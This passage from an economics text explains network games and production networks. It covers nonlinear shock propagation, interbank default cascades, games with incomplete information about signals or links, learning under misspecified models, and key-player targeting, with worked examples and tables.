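The formula for log GDP at the start of this section is an example, because v_i/n is industry i's sales divided by GDP. Gabaix points out that one can therefore calculate the aggregate effect from sales, without the input–output table. These weights add up to more than 1 because a productivity gain applies to everything a firm produces, including what other firms use as inputs.

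This is a serious objection to the claim that the network has its own effect on aggregate volatility. Two economies with the same sales and the same small shocks have the same volatility, whatever their links. One reply is that the links help determine the sales. Bahal and Lenzo (2022) estimate that US growth would have been almost 20 per cent higher per year with China's input–output structure, even with the same division of final spending among products.

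The links also determine where the losses fall. The three industries in the line have sales of 5/9, 8/9 and 5/9 of GDP. Suppose instead that each industry used only its own product as an input, and that consumers divided their spending so that sales stayed the same. A 3 per cent fall in industry 2's productivity would still lower GDP by 2.67 per cent, but industry 2's output would fall by 6 per cent and the other two industries' outputs would not change. Predicting which firms will need help therefore requires knowing the network.

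*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) challenges the use of the theorem for large shocks. Walmart and US electricity producers both have sales of about 4 per cent of GDP, so the theorem implies that a given productivity loss in either has the same effect. This is right for a small loss. But if most electricity production stopped, factories and shops could not easily switch to something else, whereas if Walmart closed, its customers could go to other shops.

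The theorem fails here because sales shares change during a large shock. When an input is hard to replace, users spend more on it as it becomes scarce, so each further loss does more damage than the last. Suppose an industry's sales rise evenly from 2 to 8 per cent of GDP as its productivity falls by 10 per cent. The initial share implies a loss of 0.2 per cent of GDP, but the average share during the shock is 5 per cent, which implies a loss of 0.5 per cent. Under Cobb–Douglas, spending shares never change. The linear formula is therefore exact for a shock of any size, but the model cannot represent a bottleneck.

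Baqaee and Farhi find that accounting for such changes almost triples the estimated effect of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. The size of the correction depends on how easily users can replace an input, how the industries are linked and how readily labour and capital can move between them. Sales figures from normal times do not contain this information, which matters most for the most damaging shocks.

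## When responses or the aggregate are not linear

In the games so far, doubling a shock has doubled its effect unless some action reached a limit. In their 2015 chapter, Acemoglu and colleagues drop this property by allowing curved responses and curved measures of the group's outcome:

```
x_i = f(Σ_j g_ij x_j + ε_i)
y = g(h(x_1) + … + h(x_n))
```

The interaction function f turns a player's input, the sum in brackets, into an action. The outcome y depends on a function h, which is applied to each action, and an aggregation function g (written without subscripts, unlike the link weights). If g(z) = h(z) = z, then y is the total of all actions. If g(z) = z and h(z) = z²/2, then y is the total payoff, because each player's equilibrium payoff is x_i²/2 even when f is curved. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that f is increasing, that every row of G sums to 1, and that all three functions are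 zero at zero, so everyone chooses zero when there are no shocks.

Their existence theorem requires that f never turns a change in input into a larger change in action:

```
|f(z) − f(z′)| ≤ β |z − z′|   for all z and z′
```

If β is below 1, or if β equals 1 and f is bounded, an equilibrium exists and is unique for almost every list of shocks. When β is below 1, each round of best responses multiplies the largest gap between two lists of actions by at most β, so there can be only one equilibrium. When β is 1, there can be two, but in a connected network every player's action must differ between them by the same amount, and f must have a slope of exactly 1 over the range in between. A weighted sum of the shocks must then equal one of a countable set of values, which has probability zero if the shocks have a continuous distribution.

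### Certainty equivalence and second-order effects

Let α be the slope of f at zero. For small shocks, the outcome is approximately

```
y ≈ α g′(0) h′(0) Σ_i v_i ε_i
```

The shocks have mean zero, so the expected value of this expression is zero in every network. Acemoglu and colleagues call this certainty equivalence, meaning that the group does as well on average as it would without shocks. If all three functions are linear, this holds exactly. Otherwise, we need the next term of the approximation to rank networks by their expected outcome.

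Near zero, player m's action is αz_m + ½f″(0)z_m², where z_m is the player's input. To first order, a unit shock to player r moves z_m by l_mr. The squared term then works like a small direct addition to player m's action, and it spreads to player i with weight l_im. Differentiating with respect to the shocks to players r and j gives

```
∂²x_i/∂ε_r∂ε_j = f″(0) Σ_m l_im l_mr l_mj
```

The factors l_mr and l_mj measure how strongly the two shocks reach player m, f″(0) is the curvature of player m's response, and l_im measures how strongly the result affects player i. Setting r = j gives the curvature of player i's response to a single shock. When r and j differ, the formula measures how far the joint effect of the two shocks departs from the sum of their separate effects.

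For example, let f(z) = 0.5z − 0.05z² in the three-player line with links of weight 1. The rows do not sum to 1, but the formula only requires the spectral radius of αG to be below 1. The table shows the change in the total after a shock to player 1. The last column gives the equilibrium nearest zero.

| Shock | First order | Second order | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| −0.4 | −0.60 | −0.69 | −0.72 |
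| −1 | −1.50 | −2.08 | No equilibrium |

A shock of −0.4 lowers the total by more than a shock of +0.4 raises it, so shocks that average zero lower the expected total. The approximation predicts this effect well for the smaller shocks but fails completely for the largest. The response becomes steeper as the input falls, and after a shock of −1 the feedback no longer dies out. The existence theorem does not cover this f, because the slope of f has no upper bound.

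A similar pattern appears in simulations of production. *Computing Endogenous Transformations in Processing Networks* (2026) applies 50,000 draws of symmetric productivity shocks to a calibrated network of industries. Curved responses lower mean output and give its distribution a longer tail of losses than of gains (skewness −0.36). According to the paper, extreme negative shocks can also leave such a network without a positive equilibrium. Baqaee and Farhi correct Hulten's theorem with a second-order term of the same kind.

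Shocks that arrive together can do more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. In an example from *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk* (2026), the failure of one particular firm has only a limited effect on the supply network, but if a second firm fails at the same time, many others have to stop production completely.

### Two rankings of networks

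Suppose first that f and h are linear and only g is curved. The expected outcome is then

```
E[y] ≈ ½ σ² g″(0) [α h′(0)]² Σ_i v_i²
```

This contains the same sum of squared influences as the variance of the total. So if g is concave, meaning that bad totals hurt more than good totals help, the least volatile networks do best. Networks with equal influence rank first and the star ranks last. A convex g reverses the ranking. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that their 2012 results on production networks come from the concavity of the aggregate, since focusing on volatility amounts to choosing a concave g such as g(z) = −z².

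Curved responses lead to a different ranking. If g(z) = h(z) = z, the expected total is

```
E[y] ≈ ½ σ² f″(0) Σ_m v_m Σ_i l_mi²
```

In a symmetric network whose rows sum to 1, every player has the same influence, so the sum of the squared entries of L determines the ranking. The table compares three such networks of 100 players with α = 0.5. In the ring, each player follows the average of two neighbours.

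| Network | Expected total, f″(0) = −0.1 | Expected total, f″(0) = 0.1 | Expected total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −10.2σ² | 10.2σ² | 12.8σ² |
| Ring | −15.4σ² | 15.4σ² | 19.2σ² |
| 50 separate pairs | −22.2σ² | 22.2σ² | 27.8σ² |

With linear responses, the total would be equally volatile in all three networks. With concave responses, one large movement in a player's input reduces performance more than many small ones, so the complete network performs best because it spreads each shock most thinly. With convex responses, large movements improve performance, so the complete network performs worst.

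Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this holds against every other symmetric network without self-links. The sum of the squared entries of L equals Σ_k 1/(1 − αλ_k)², where the λ_k are the eigenvalues of G. The largest eigenvalue is 1 and the eigenvalues add up to zero, so the other n − 1 add up to −1. Since 1/(1 − αλ)² is convex in λ, the sum is smallest when these n − 1 eigenvalues are equal, as they are in the complete network.

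The best network also depends on which outcome is measured. The last column of the table shows that total payoff, as in the linear game, is highest where individual actions vary most. When everyone would choose zero without shocks, the curvature of f has no second-order effect on total payoff. A planner who cares about payoffs would then prefer the separate pairs, even if concave responses make them the worst network for total activity.

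### Players with equal influence

When two players have different influences, a small enough negative shock does more damage if it hits the one with more influence, whatever the shape of f. In a regular network all influences are equal, and the second-order term breaks the tie. With linear g and h, a shock ε to player i changes the total by a fixed multiple of

```
αvε + ½ f″(0) v ε² Σ_m l_mi²,   where Σ_m l_mi² = v²/n + n d_i²
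```

Here v = 1/(1 − α) is the common influence, and d_i is player i's concentration centrality, the standard deviation of the entries in column i of L. (The chapter prints a variance where the identity needs n times the variance, but this doesn't affect the ranking.)

Suppose player 1 has links of weight 1/4 to four others, who form two pairs with links of weight 3/4. At α = 0.5, everyone has an influence of 2. A unit shock to player 1 moves player 1's input by 1.11 and each of the others by 0.22, so d_1 is 0.36. A shock to player 2, one of the four, mostly affects player 2 and its partner, and d_2 is 0.43. If f″(0) = −0.1, a shock of −1 lowers the total by about 1.14 when it hits player 1 and by 1.17 when it hits player 2. If f″(0) = 0.1, the losses are 0.86 and 0.83, so player 1 becomes more important. These differences are small, so concentration centrality is useful mainly when influences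 are equal or very close.

### Bank repayments

Debts between banks produce responses that are concave in good times and convex in bad times. Suppose each of n banks owes a total of ξ to other banks and is owed the same amount. Bank i holds a share g_im of bank m's debt. After setting aside what it owes to senior creditors such as depositors, each bank has outside assets of a. Its total repayment to other banks is

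```
x_i = max(min(Σ_m g_im x_m + a + ε_i, ξ), 0)
```

A bank pays what it has, up to the amount ξ that it owes. As a function of its input, the repayment stays at zero, then rises with a slope of 1, then stays at ξ. The function is convex around the lower bend and concave around the upper one.

If a is positive and there are no shocks, every bank pays in full. The banks are then just past the upper bend, where a large enough loss reduces repayments but a gain does not increase them. If a is negative, no bank pays anything, because any common repayment x would leave each bank with x + a, which is less than x. The banks are then below the lower bend, where only gains can change repayments. If a falls from positive to negative, the system therefore moves from a concave region to a convex one, and the complete network should go from the best network to the worst.

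This argument applies the small-shock approximation beyond the range where it is reliable. Every derivative is zero on the flat parts of f, so the approximation predicts no effect until a shock reaches a bend. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that a smooth function can approximate f as closely as one likes with the same economic implications. Payments can also jump near a = 0, as in the three-bank example by Massai and colleagues, and no Taylor expansion can describe a jump.

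Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, avoid these problems with an exact analysis of how many banks default after one of them loses an amount ε. They find a threshold at ε = na, the combined spare assets of all the banks. If interbank debts are large enough, the complete network has the fewest defaults below the threshold and a one-way ring has the most. Above it, every bank defaults in both networks.

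In the next table, four banks each have a = 1 and ξ = 20, so the threshold is 4. Each also owes 10 to senior creditors. In the two-way ring, each bank owes half its debt to each neighbour.

| Network | Defaults, ε = 3.5 | Total repaid | Defaults, ε = 6 | Total repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 77.5 | 4 | 9 |
| Two-way ring | 3 | 76 | 4 | 10 |
| One-way ring | 3 | 75.5 | 4 | 6 |
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 41 | 2 | 41 |

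After a loss of 3.5, the bank in the complete network falls 2.5 short. Each of its three creditors loses 0.83, which their spare assets can cover. In the one-way ring, a single creditor loses the whole 2.5, uses its 1 unit of spare assets and passes on a shortfall of 1.5, so the next bank fails too.

A loss of 6 is more than the banks can absorb together, so senior creditors bear part of it. In the complete network, senior creditors lose 2 after all four banks have used up their spare assets. With separate pairs, they lose 4 and the other pair is unharmed. Dense links let more of the banks' spare assets absorb the loss, while weak links between groups leave more of it to senior creditors. This helps explain why Allen and Gale (2000) found that denser links protect banks while some later models found the opposite.

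The exact result differs slightly from the small-shock ranking. Among the symmetric networks in the table, the complete network has the lowest total repayment after the larger shock, as the convex case predicts. But it has the same number of defaults as the two-way ring, because at most four banks can fail.

Spreading debts more evenly does not always help, even when the shock is small. Suppose bank 1 suffers the loss of 3.5 in the two-way ring. If banks 1 and 2 owe each other three quarters of their debts instead of half, and banks 3 and 4 do the same, bank 4 just survives and the number of defaults falls from three to two. Under the even split, money that would have kept bank 4 solvent went to a bank that failed anyway.

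To find out which banks fail after a large shock to bank j, Acemoglu and colleagues define the harmonic distance:

```
m_ij = 1 + Σ_(k≠j) g_ik m_kj,   with m_jj = 0
```

The distance m_ij is the average number of steps it takes to get from bank i to bank j by moving repeatedly to a random debtor, with probabilities given by the shares g_ik. If bank j repays nothing, bank i can repay at most a × m_ij, since each step adds a bank's spare assets. Bank i therefore defaults if m_ij is below ξ/a. In the complete network above, the other three banks are each at distance 3 from the failed bank, and each repays 3 after the loss of 6. In the two-way ring, the distances and repayments are 3, 4 and 3. If ξ were 3.5, the bank opposite the failed one would survive in the two-way ring, but no bank would survive in the complete network. Influence could not be used to identify the dangerous banks here because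 it is the same for all of them.

Several shocks have much the same effect as one large one. If p banks each lose ε, the threshold for ε falls to na/p. The reversal is less abrupt when a bank in trouble can raise money by selling part of its long-term investments. For an intermediate range of shocks, the complete network then still does better than the ring but can do worse than a network of weakly linked groups.

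### Non-linear games with a potential

Taylor expansions describe behaviour near one equilibrium. Zenou and Zhou (2022), in *Network Games Made Simple*, analyse the whole game when G is symmetric. A curved response usually rules out an exact potential function, because a neighbour's effect on a player's marginal payoff depends on the slope of f at that player's input, and the slopes differ between players. Zenou and Zhou avoid this by rewriting the equilibrium condition. If f is increasing, x_i = f(Σ_j g_ij x_j) is equivalent to f⁻¹(x_i) = Σ_j g_ij x_j. Whenever one side is larger in the first equation, the same side is larger in the second. The neighbours' actions now enter linearly, which yields the function

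```
φ(x) = ½ Σ_i Σ_j g_ij x_i x_j − Σ_i ∫₀^(x_i) f⁻¹(s) ds
```

The derivative of φ with respect to x_i is positive when x_i is below player i's best response and negative when it is above. Each player's best response therefore maximises φ, given the others' actions, although a change in φ no longer equals the player's gain in payoff. Zenou and Zhou call such a function a best-response potential. If the steepest slope of f is below 1/λ_max(G), where λ_max(G) is the largest eigenvalue of G, then φ is strictly concave and the equilibrium is unique. For f(z) = αz, this is the familiar condition α < 1/λ_max(G).

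With a cost of x_i³/3 and b_i = 1, the best response is the square root of 1 + α Σ_j g_ij x_j, and its slope is at most α/2. In the line, the condition guarantees a unique equilibrium for every α below 1.41, twice the limit in the linear game. If b_i = 0 and α = 1, the slope is infinite at zero, so the condition fails and the line has two equilibria, (0, 0, 0) and about (1.26, 1.59, 1.26).

The method also works for some games with substitutes, including the provision of local public goods. Suppose a player's benefit is the logarithm of the sum of their own and their neighbours' provision. If each unit costs 1, the line has the two equilibria found earlier, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), and in both somebody contributes nothing. If the cost is x_i²/2 instead, the first small contribution costs almost nothing, so everyone contributes, and the only equilibrium is about (0.79, 0.49, 0.79). Zenou and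 Zhou prove that with such costs, the centre of a star always provides less than the players around it. Equilibria in which some players contribute nothing therefore depend on linear costs.

The potential requires a network that is symmetric or can be made symmetric by rescaling. On other directed networks, rewriting the conditions can still simplify the problem, but uniqueness requires a separate test. *Sign-Equivalent Transformations and Equilibrium Systems* (Zenou and Zhou, 2025) applies the same approach to production networks and competition between firms.

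People may also belong to several networks and have limited time to divide among them. *Games on Multiplex Networks* (Zenou and Zhou, 2024) gives each player a payoff that is a weighted sum of logarithms, one for each network. Suppose someone has ten hours for work and family, values both equally and spends five on each. If colleagues' efforts become worth two hours of the person's own work, the person moves to four hours of work and six of family, and relatives then respond to the change. A shock therefore spreads between networks even if they have no links in common. The logarithms make the payoffs non-linear, but the game still has a quadratic best-response potential. In the version published in 2026, Zenou and Zhou report that models with a single network can give sharply different predictions.

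## When players do not observe each other's shocks

So far, every player has seen every shock before choosing. Real players often know less: a student may not hear that a friend is ill, and a firm rarely knows its rivals' costs. Let E_i denote an expected value based on what player i knows. Player i's payoff is linear in the neighbours' actions, so only the expected values of those actions matter, and the best response becomes

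```
x_i = E_i[b_i + ε_i] + α Σ_j g_ij E_i[x_j]
```

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player has a rule that turns their information into an action, and each rule is a best response to the other players' rules. For now, the players know the network and α, and no limit on actions binds.

Player j's action depends on what j expects, so player i needs expectations about j's expectations. If we write t_i for b_i + ε_i and substitute the best responses into one another, we get

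```
x_i = E_i[t_i] + α Σ_j g_ij E_i[E_j[t_j]]
      + α² Σ_j Σ_k g_ij g_jk E_i[E_j[E_k[t_k]]] + …
```

This is the familiar sum over chains, except that a chain of k links now contains k + 1 nested expectations.

### Shocks that only one player sees

Suppose the shocks are independent and each player sees only their own. Each player then expects the others' shocks to be zero. The equilibrium is x_i = (Lb)_i + ε_i, which in the line at α = 0.5 gives 3 + ε_1, 4 + ε_2 and 3 + ε_3. A shock changes only the action of the player it hits, because the others don't observe it and so can't respond. The variance of total action is 3σ², compared with 34σ² when everyone sees all the shocks.

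When actions are substitutes, private shocks can make the total more volatile. In the line at δ = 0.4, the variance of the total is 1.64σ² with full information and 3σ² with private shocks, because neighbours cannot offset shocks they do not observe.

If the shocks are correlated, a player's own shock is a clue to the others. For normally distributed shocks with equal variances and a correlation of r between every pair, E_i[ε_j] = rε_i. Let β_i be player i's response to their own shock. Matching coefficients in the best response gives

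```
β_i = 1 + αr Σ_j g_ij β_j
```

The responses are therefore the Katz–Bonacich centralities at an interaction strength of αr. In the line with α = 0.5 and r = 0.5, they are 1.43, 1.71 and 1.43. The variance of the total is about 14σ², compared with 67σ² when every player observes all the shocks. At r = 1, players can infer all the shocks from their own, and the responses rise to 3, 4 and 3.

In *Quadratic Games*, Lambert, Martini and Ostrovsky (2018) prove a general version of this result. Their version allows signals to be related in any way when the signals can take only finitely many values. They treat each combination of a player and a possible signal as a separate player. The weight between two such players is the original weight times the probability that one player, given their signal, assigns to the other's signal. The game has exactly one Bayesian Nash equilibrium if the resulting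 matrix is invertible, and otherwise has none or infinitely many. If we multiply all interactions by a common factor, the matrix fails to be invertible for at most finitely many values of that factor.

For signals with infinitely many possible values, Lambert and colleagues require certain conditional expectations to be linear, as they are for normal distributions. There is then generally one equilibrium in which actions are linear in the signals, though their theorem does not rule out non-linear equilibria. In the correlated example, having a single linear equilibrium requires both I − αG, which determines average actions, and I − αrG, which determines responses to shocks, to be invertible.

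### Public and private signals

Now suppose that all incentives change by the same unknown amount θ, as when a new law affects a whole industry. Everyone sees a public signal y = θ + noise, such as an official forecast, and each player also sees a private signal s_i = θ + noise. All the noise terms are normal and independent, and the players have no other information about θ. Player i's estimate is

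```
E_i[θ] = w s_i + (1 − w) y
```

The weight w is the precision of a private signal divided by the sum of the private and public precisions, where precision means 1 divided by the variance of the noise.

Player i expects player j's private signal to equal E_i[θ], so E_i[E_j[θ]] = w² s_i + (1 − w²) y. Each further layer of expectations multiplies the weight on s_i by w. If w = 0.5, s_i = 2 and y = 0, player i expects θ to be 1 and expects a neighbour's expectation of θ to be 0.5, and the next layer is 0.25. Morris and Shin (2002) show in *Social Value of Public Information* that these nested expectations approach the public signal y as the number of layers increases.

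Putting them into the sum over chains gives the equilibrium. Let m_i(α) be player i's Katz–Bonacich centrality at interaction strength α. Apart from the constant (Lb)_i, player i's action is

```
w m_i(αw) s_i + [m_i(α) − w m_i(αw)] y
```

The table gives these weights for the line with α = 0.5 and w = 0.5.

| Player | Weight on private signal | Weight on public signal | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
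| Someone with no neighbours | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.71 | 2.29 | 76% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 3.14 | 79% |

Player 2 relies most on the public signal because more chains start from player 2, and a private signal reveals less about what happens at the end of a longer chain. If the public signal is too high by 1, total activity rises by 7.7, compared with 1.5 for three unconnected players. An equal error in player 2's private signal raises the total by only 0.86. *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2007) similarly finds that complementarity makes actions more sensitive to public information, which raises aggregate volatility.

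With substitutes, Morris and Shin find that identical players lean towards their private signals to avoid acting alike. This need not hold for everyone in a network. On the line with δ = 0.4 and w = 0.5, player 2 puts a weight of 0.33 on the private signal and −0.03 on the public one. Good public news makes player 2 do slightly less, because both neighbours will do more. Players 1 and 3 put slightly more weight on the public signal (0.45) than on their private signals (0.43).

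### When public information does harm

Since players rely so heavily on public signals, a noisy one can make them worse off. In Morris and Shin's model, a large population tries to match both θ and the average action, with weight α on the average. Each player's private signal then gets weight w(1 − α)/(1 − αw), which is less than w, its share of the total precision. Competition to match the average is zero-sum, so a planner cares only about how far actions are from θ.

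Suppose α = 0.75 and the noise in the private signals has a variance of 1. Without a public signal, the average squared distance from θ is 1. A public signal with a noise variance of 8 raises this to 1.33, because players give it a weight of one third, although a weight of one ninth would minimize the distance. The public signal reduces the distance only if its noise variance is below 2. More precise public information can increase the distance only if α exceeds 0.5 and the players have private signals.

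This result depends on leaving coordination out of welfare. Murayama (2025), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, counts it, and finds that public information can still do harm if players differ enough in whom they want to match. In the notation used here, player i's loss is

```
(1 − α Σ_j g_ij)(x_i − θ)² + α Σ_j g_ij (x_i − x_j)²
```

where α Σ_j g_ij is below 1. The weights on the two signals now add up to 1 for every player, and the public signal's weight is (1 − w)m_i(αw), so it is proportional to centrality. Adding the public signal harms player i exactly when

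```
m_i² < α Σ_j g_ij m_j (m_j − 2)
```

with all centralities at strength αw. This cannot happen if every player has the same total weight on others. It requires a player with low centrality who wants to match players with high centrality.

In Murayama's example, Bob and Carol want to match each other, and Ann, who is new to the team, wants to match Bob. Let Bob and Carol put a weight of 0.95 on each other and Ann a weight of 0.3 on Bob. The noise variance is 1 for private signals and 9 for the public signal, so w = 0.9. Bob and Carol each put 69 per cent of their weight on the public signal, and Ann puts 29 per cent of hers on it. The table shows their expected losses.

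| Information | Ann | Bob and Carol, each |
|---|---|---|
| Private signals only | 1.30 | 1.95 |
| Private and public signals | 1.49 | 0.40 |

Ann learns something about both θ and Bob's action from the public signal, but Bob and Carol can also use this noisy signal to coordinate, which moves Bob's action further from θ. Ann then finds it harder to stay close to both θ and Bob's action. To isolate this effect, Murayama gives Carol a separate signal of the same precision in place of the one she shares with the others. Bob's weight on the public signal falls to 10 per cent, and Ann's loss falls to 1.11.

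The public signal still reduces the group's total loss here, but it would increase that loss if 16 or more people were in Ann's position. Total welfare can fall only in directed networks, where many people follow a few who do not follow them back. The same conflict can lead people to withhold information. If only Ann received the extra signal, she would keep it to herself, because her loss would be 1.20 instead of the 1.49 she would face if she published it. Publishing it would reduce the three players' combined loss by 2.9, compared with only 0.1 if she kept it private.

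### What information makes the total most volatile?

*Information and volatility* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2015) studies identical players with linear best responses who face both a common shock and individual shocks. Aggregate volatility is highest when signals contain no noise but mix the two kinds of shock, so that players cannot tell them apart. Full information therefore does not produce the most volatility in this model, although it produced much more than private information in the line at α = 0.5.

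An example without any interaction shows why. A very large number of players each want to choose c + e_i, where the common shock c has variance 1 and the individual shock e_i has variance 3. If they see both shocks, the individual shocks average out and the average action is c. Suppose instead that each player sees only 3c + e_i. The best estimate of c + e_i is then half of that sum. Players respond too little to their own shocks and too much to the common one, and the average action is 1.5c.

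The next table gives the variance of the average action and adds the case in which players also respond to that average with strength α = 0.5.

| What each player sees | α = 0 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| c and e_i separately | 1 | 4 |
| c + e_i | 1 | 1.31 |
| 3c + e_i | 2.25 | 5.76 |
| 5.16c + e_i | 2.02 | 6.66 |

The highest value in each column is the maximum over all possible signals. Individual shocks cancel out in the average, but larger ones still raise this maximum because they make the signals more confusing. Bergemann and colleagues describe the increase as linear in the variance of the individual shocks. In the example without interaction it is close to linear, with variances of 3, 8 and 15 giving maximum volatilities of 2.25, 4 and 6.25.

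A similar confusion may affect financial markets. Miao, Wu and Young (2021) prove in *Macro-financial volatility under dispersed information* that share prices in their model become arbitrarily volatile as the variance of individual shocks grows. Their model also assumes small departures from fully rational expectations. Neither result concerns players in different network positions, where the most destabilising information could depend on who receives it.

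### When players do not know the network

People usually know their own friends better than their friends' friends. In *Games Under Network Uncertainty*, Chaudhuri, Sarangi and Tzavellas (2023) assume that an undirected network is drawn at random from a distribution all players know, and that each player sees only their own links. They prove that the game has exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium if 0 ≤ α < 1/(n − 1). The same condition guarantees uniqueness when players know the whole network.

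Suppose there are three players with b_i = 1 and α = 0.25, and all eight possible networks are equally likely. A player who sees a link to a neighbour thinks that the neighbour has a second link with probability one half. If a_1 and a_2 are the actions of players with one and two links, then

```
a_1 = 1 + 0.25 (a_1 + a_2)/2
a_2 = 1 + 0.5 (a_1 + a_2)/2
```

The solution is a_1 = 1.4 and a_2 = 1.8, and a player with no links chooses 1. The table compares this solution with the one under full knowledge.

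| Actual network | Knowing only own links | Knowing the network |
|---|---|---|
| One link, for the two linked players | 1.4, 1.4 | 1.33, 1.33 |
| Line | 1.4, 1.8, 1.4 | 1.43, 1.71, 1.43 |
| Triangle | 1.8, 1.8, 1.8 | 2, 2, 2 |

In the line, player 2 chooses a higher action than with full knowledge because players 1 and 3 might be linked to each other. This action is not simply the average of player 2's full-knowledge actions in the two possible networks, (1.71 + 2)/2 = 1.86, because player 2 also has to allow for its neighbours' uncertainty. In general, Chaudhuri and colleagues show that players add up expected chains, updating the expectation at each step to match what the next player in the chain would know.

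Players with more links do not necessarily know more about the network. In another of their examples, everyone knows that the network consists of a core, whose members are linked to everybody, and a periphery linked only to the core. Peripheral players can work out the whole network from their own links, because their neighbours are exactly the core. Core players are linked to everyone, so they cannot tell which of their neighbours are also in the core. If there are at least seven players and no more than half are in the core, the core players do more than they would if they knew the whole network. The peripheral players respond by doing more too, although they know the network.

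In *Network games with incomplete information*, de Martí Beltran and Zenou (2015) instead study players who know the links but only partly know the reward for their own effort or the strength of interaction. There is again a single equilibrium, in which each player's effort is a weighted combination of different Katz–Bonacich centralities. The action given above for public and private signals has the same form, with centralities at strengths α and αw.

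The average response to a signal can also depend on whether players' preferences are related. In an example by Lambert and colleagues, each player knows their own weight on matching the average action but not the others' weights. Suppose the weights are 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, and each player's best estimate is half the value of their private signal. If the weights are independent across players, the average response to the signal is 0.33, the same as if everyone had a weight of 0.5. If all players always have the same weight, the average response falls to 0.31, because a player with a high weight expects the others to respond weakly too and so responds even less.

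### Learning with a wrong model

All these players have correct beliefs about the probabilities. People who repeat a game may instead hold wrong beliefs, and in some cases this does not change the equilibrium. A player's best response depends on the neighbours' actions only through their total influence, α Σ_j g_ij x_j, so a player can be wrong about every link and still choose correctly.

Battigalli, Panebianco and Pin (2020), in *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games*, assume that players observe only their own payoffs. In a selfconfirming equilibrium, everyone chooses the best action given their beliefs, and what they observe does not contradict those beliefs. In the line at α = 0.5, player 1 chooses 3 and receives 4.5. Player 1 knows that the payoff is 3 − 4.5 plus three times the neighbours' influence, and can therefore infer that the influence is 2. The best response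 is 3 whether player 1 attributes this influence to one neighbour or to ten. If every player is sure to be active, the selfconfirming equilibria are therefore exactly the Nash equilibria.

A player who chooses zero learns nothing, because the payoff is then zero whatever the neighbours do. Suppose player 2 wrongly believes that the neighbours reduce its incentive by more than 1. Player 2 then stays at zero, players 1 and 3 choose 1, and player 2 never discovers the mistake, although the Nash equilibrium is (3, 4, 3). In one of Battigalli and colleagues' examples, a game with four players has one Nash equilibrium but 16 selfconfirming equilibria, one for each possible set of active players. An earlier version, *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* (2018), notes that the set of inactive players can only grow as the players learn, because a player who stops never gets a reason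 to start again.

Active players can also make mistakes if their payoffs include a benefit that does not depend on their own action. For example, suppose each unit of the other players' activity gives player 1 an extra 1/3, just as a busier social network can be more enjoyable for everyone. If player 1 attributes this benefit to its own links, the actions settle at 4, 4.67 and 3.33 instead of 3, 4 and 3. The error raises the total payoff, because players whose actions are complements otherwise do too little. Battigalli and colleagues suggest this may be why online platforms send users messages that make them feel well connected.

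*Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (Zhu and Han, 2026) studies players who observe their neighbours' influence with noise and fit a simplified model to it. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each player acts optimally given their model, and the model's parameters fit the observations as well as possible. If players treat the influence as a constant, they learn its true average and play the Nash equilibrium.

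Zhu and Han also claim that players who watch only some of their neighbours reach a different equilibrium, as if the other links did not exist. Their own formula contradicts this. The fitted parameter equals the true influence divided by the average action of the watched neighbours, so the player predicts the influence exactly. In the line at α = 0.5, suppose player 2 watches only player 1. Player 1 chooses 3 and the true influence on player 2 is also 3, so player 2 estimates a coefficient of 1 and correctly chooses 4.

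The equilibrium does change if players assume a value for the parameter. If everyone in the line knows the sum of their own link weights but assumes their neighbours are as active as the average player, they choose 2.5, 4 and 2.5. This approximation is more accurate in large groups where everyone has many neighbours and similar incentives.

Someone who controls what players observe can also move the equilibrium. Zhu and Han call this "cognitive arbitrage". If players treat the influence as a constant, overstating it to player 2 by 0.1 has the same effect as a shock of 0.1 to player 2's incentive, and the total rises by 0.4.

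Even when a wrong model leaves the equilibrium unchanged, it can distort the response to a shock. Suppose player 2 still watches only player 1 and keeps the coefficient at 1 after a shock. A unit shock at either end of the line should raise the total by 3. Instead, a shock to player 3 raises it by only 1, because player 2 does not react, and a shock to player 1 raises it by 5, because player 2 reacts too strongly. The error disappears only if player 2 re-estimates the coefficient from observations made after the shock.

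## Choosing whom to target

An outside planner, such as a government or an employer, may want to change the outcome of a network game by removing a player, changing the players' incentives or weakening the shocks that hit them. The best player to target can depend on the intervention.

### Removing a player

Ballester and colleagues consider a planner who can remove one player and wants total activity to fall as far as possible, as when police can arrest one member of a criminal network. They call the best choice the key player. Removing player k has the same effect on total activity as holding k's action at zero, so the earlier formula for fixing a player gives the fall in the total:

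```
v_k x_k / l_kk
```

If the network is symmetric and every b_i is 1, both v_k and x_k equal the player's centrality m_k, and the total falls by m_k²/l_kk, which Ballester and colleagues call intercentrality. In the line at α = 0.5, intercentrality is 3²/1.5 = 6 for each end player and 4²/2 = 8 for player 2. Without player 2, the others choose 1 each, so the total falls from 10 to 2.

Intercentrality is the total weight of all chains that visit player k. Each of these chains can be split at its first visit to k. The parts that start at k have total weight m_k. The chains that end at k have total weight v_k, but some of them also visit k earlier. Dividing v_k by l_kk, the total weight of round trips from k, gives the total weight of the chains that visit k only at their end.

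The key player need not be the most active. In an example with 11 players, player 1 connects two groups of five. Within each group, everyone is linked to everyone else. Player 1 is linked to two members of each group, and player 2 is one of these four.

| Player | Centrality, α = 0.1 | Intercentrality, α = 0.1 | Centrality, α = 0.2 | Intercentrality, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
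| 2 and three others like it | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
| The other six | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

Player 2 has the most links and the highest centrality at both interaction strengths. At α = 0.1, short chains contribute most of the centrality, and player 2 is also the key player. At α = 0.2, close to the threshold of 0.213, long chains contribute much more. Many of them cross between the groups, and every chain that crosses passes through player 1, who becomes the key player.

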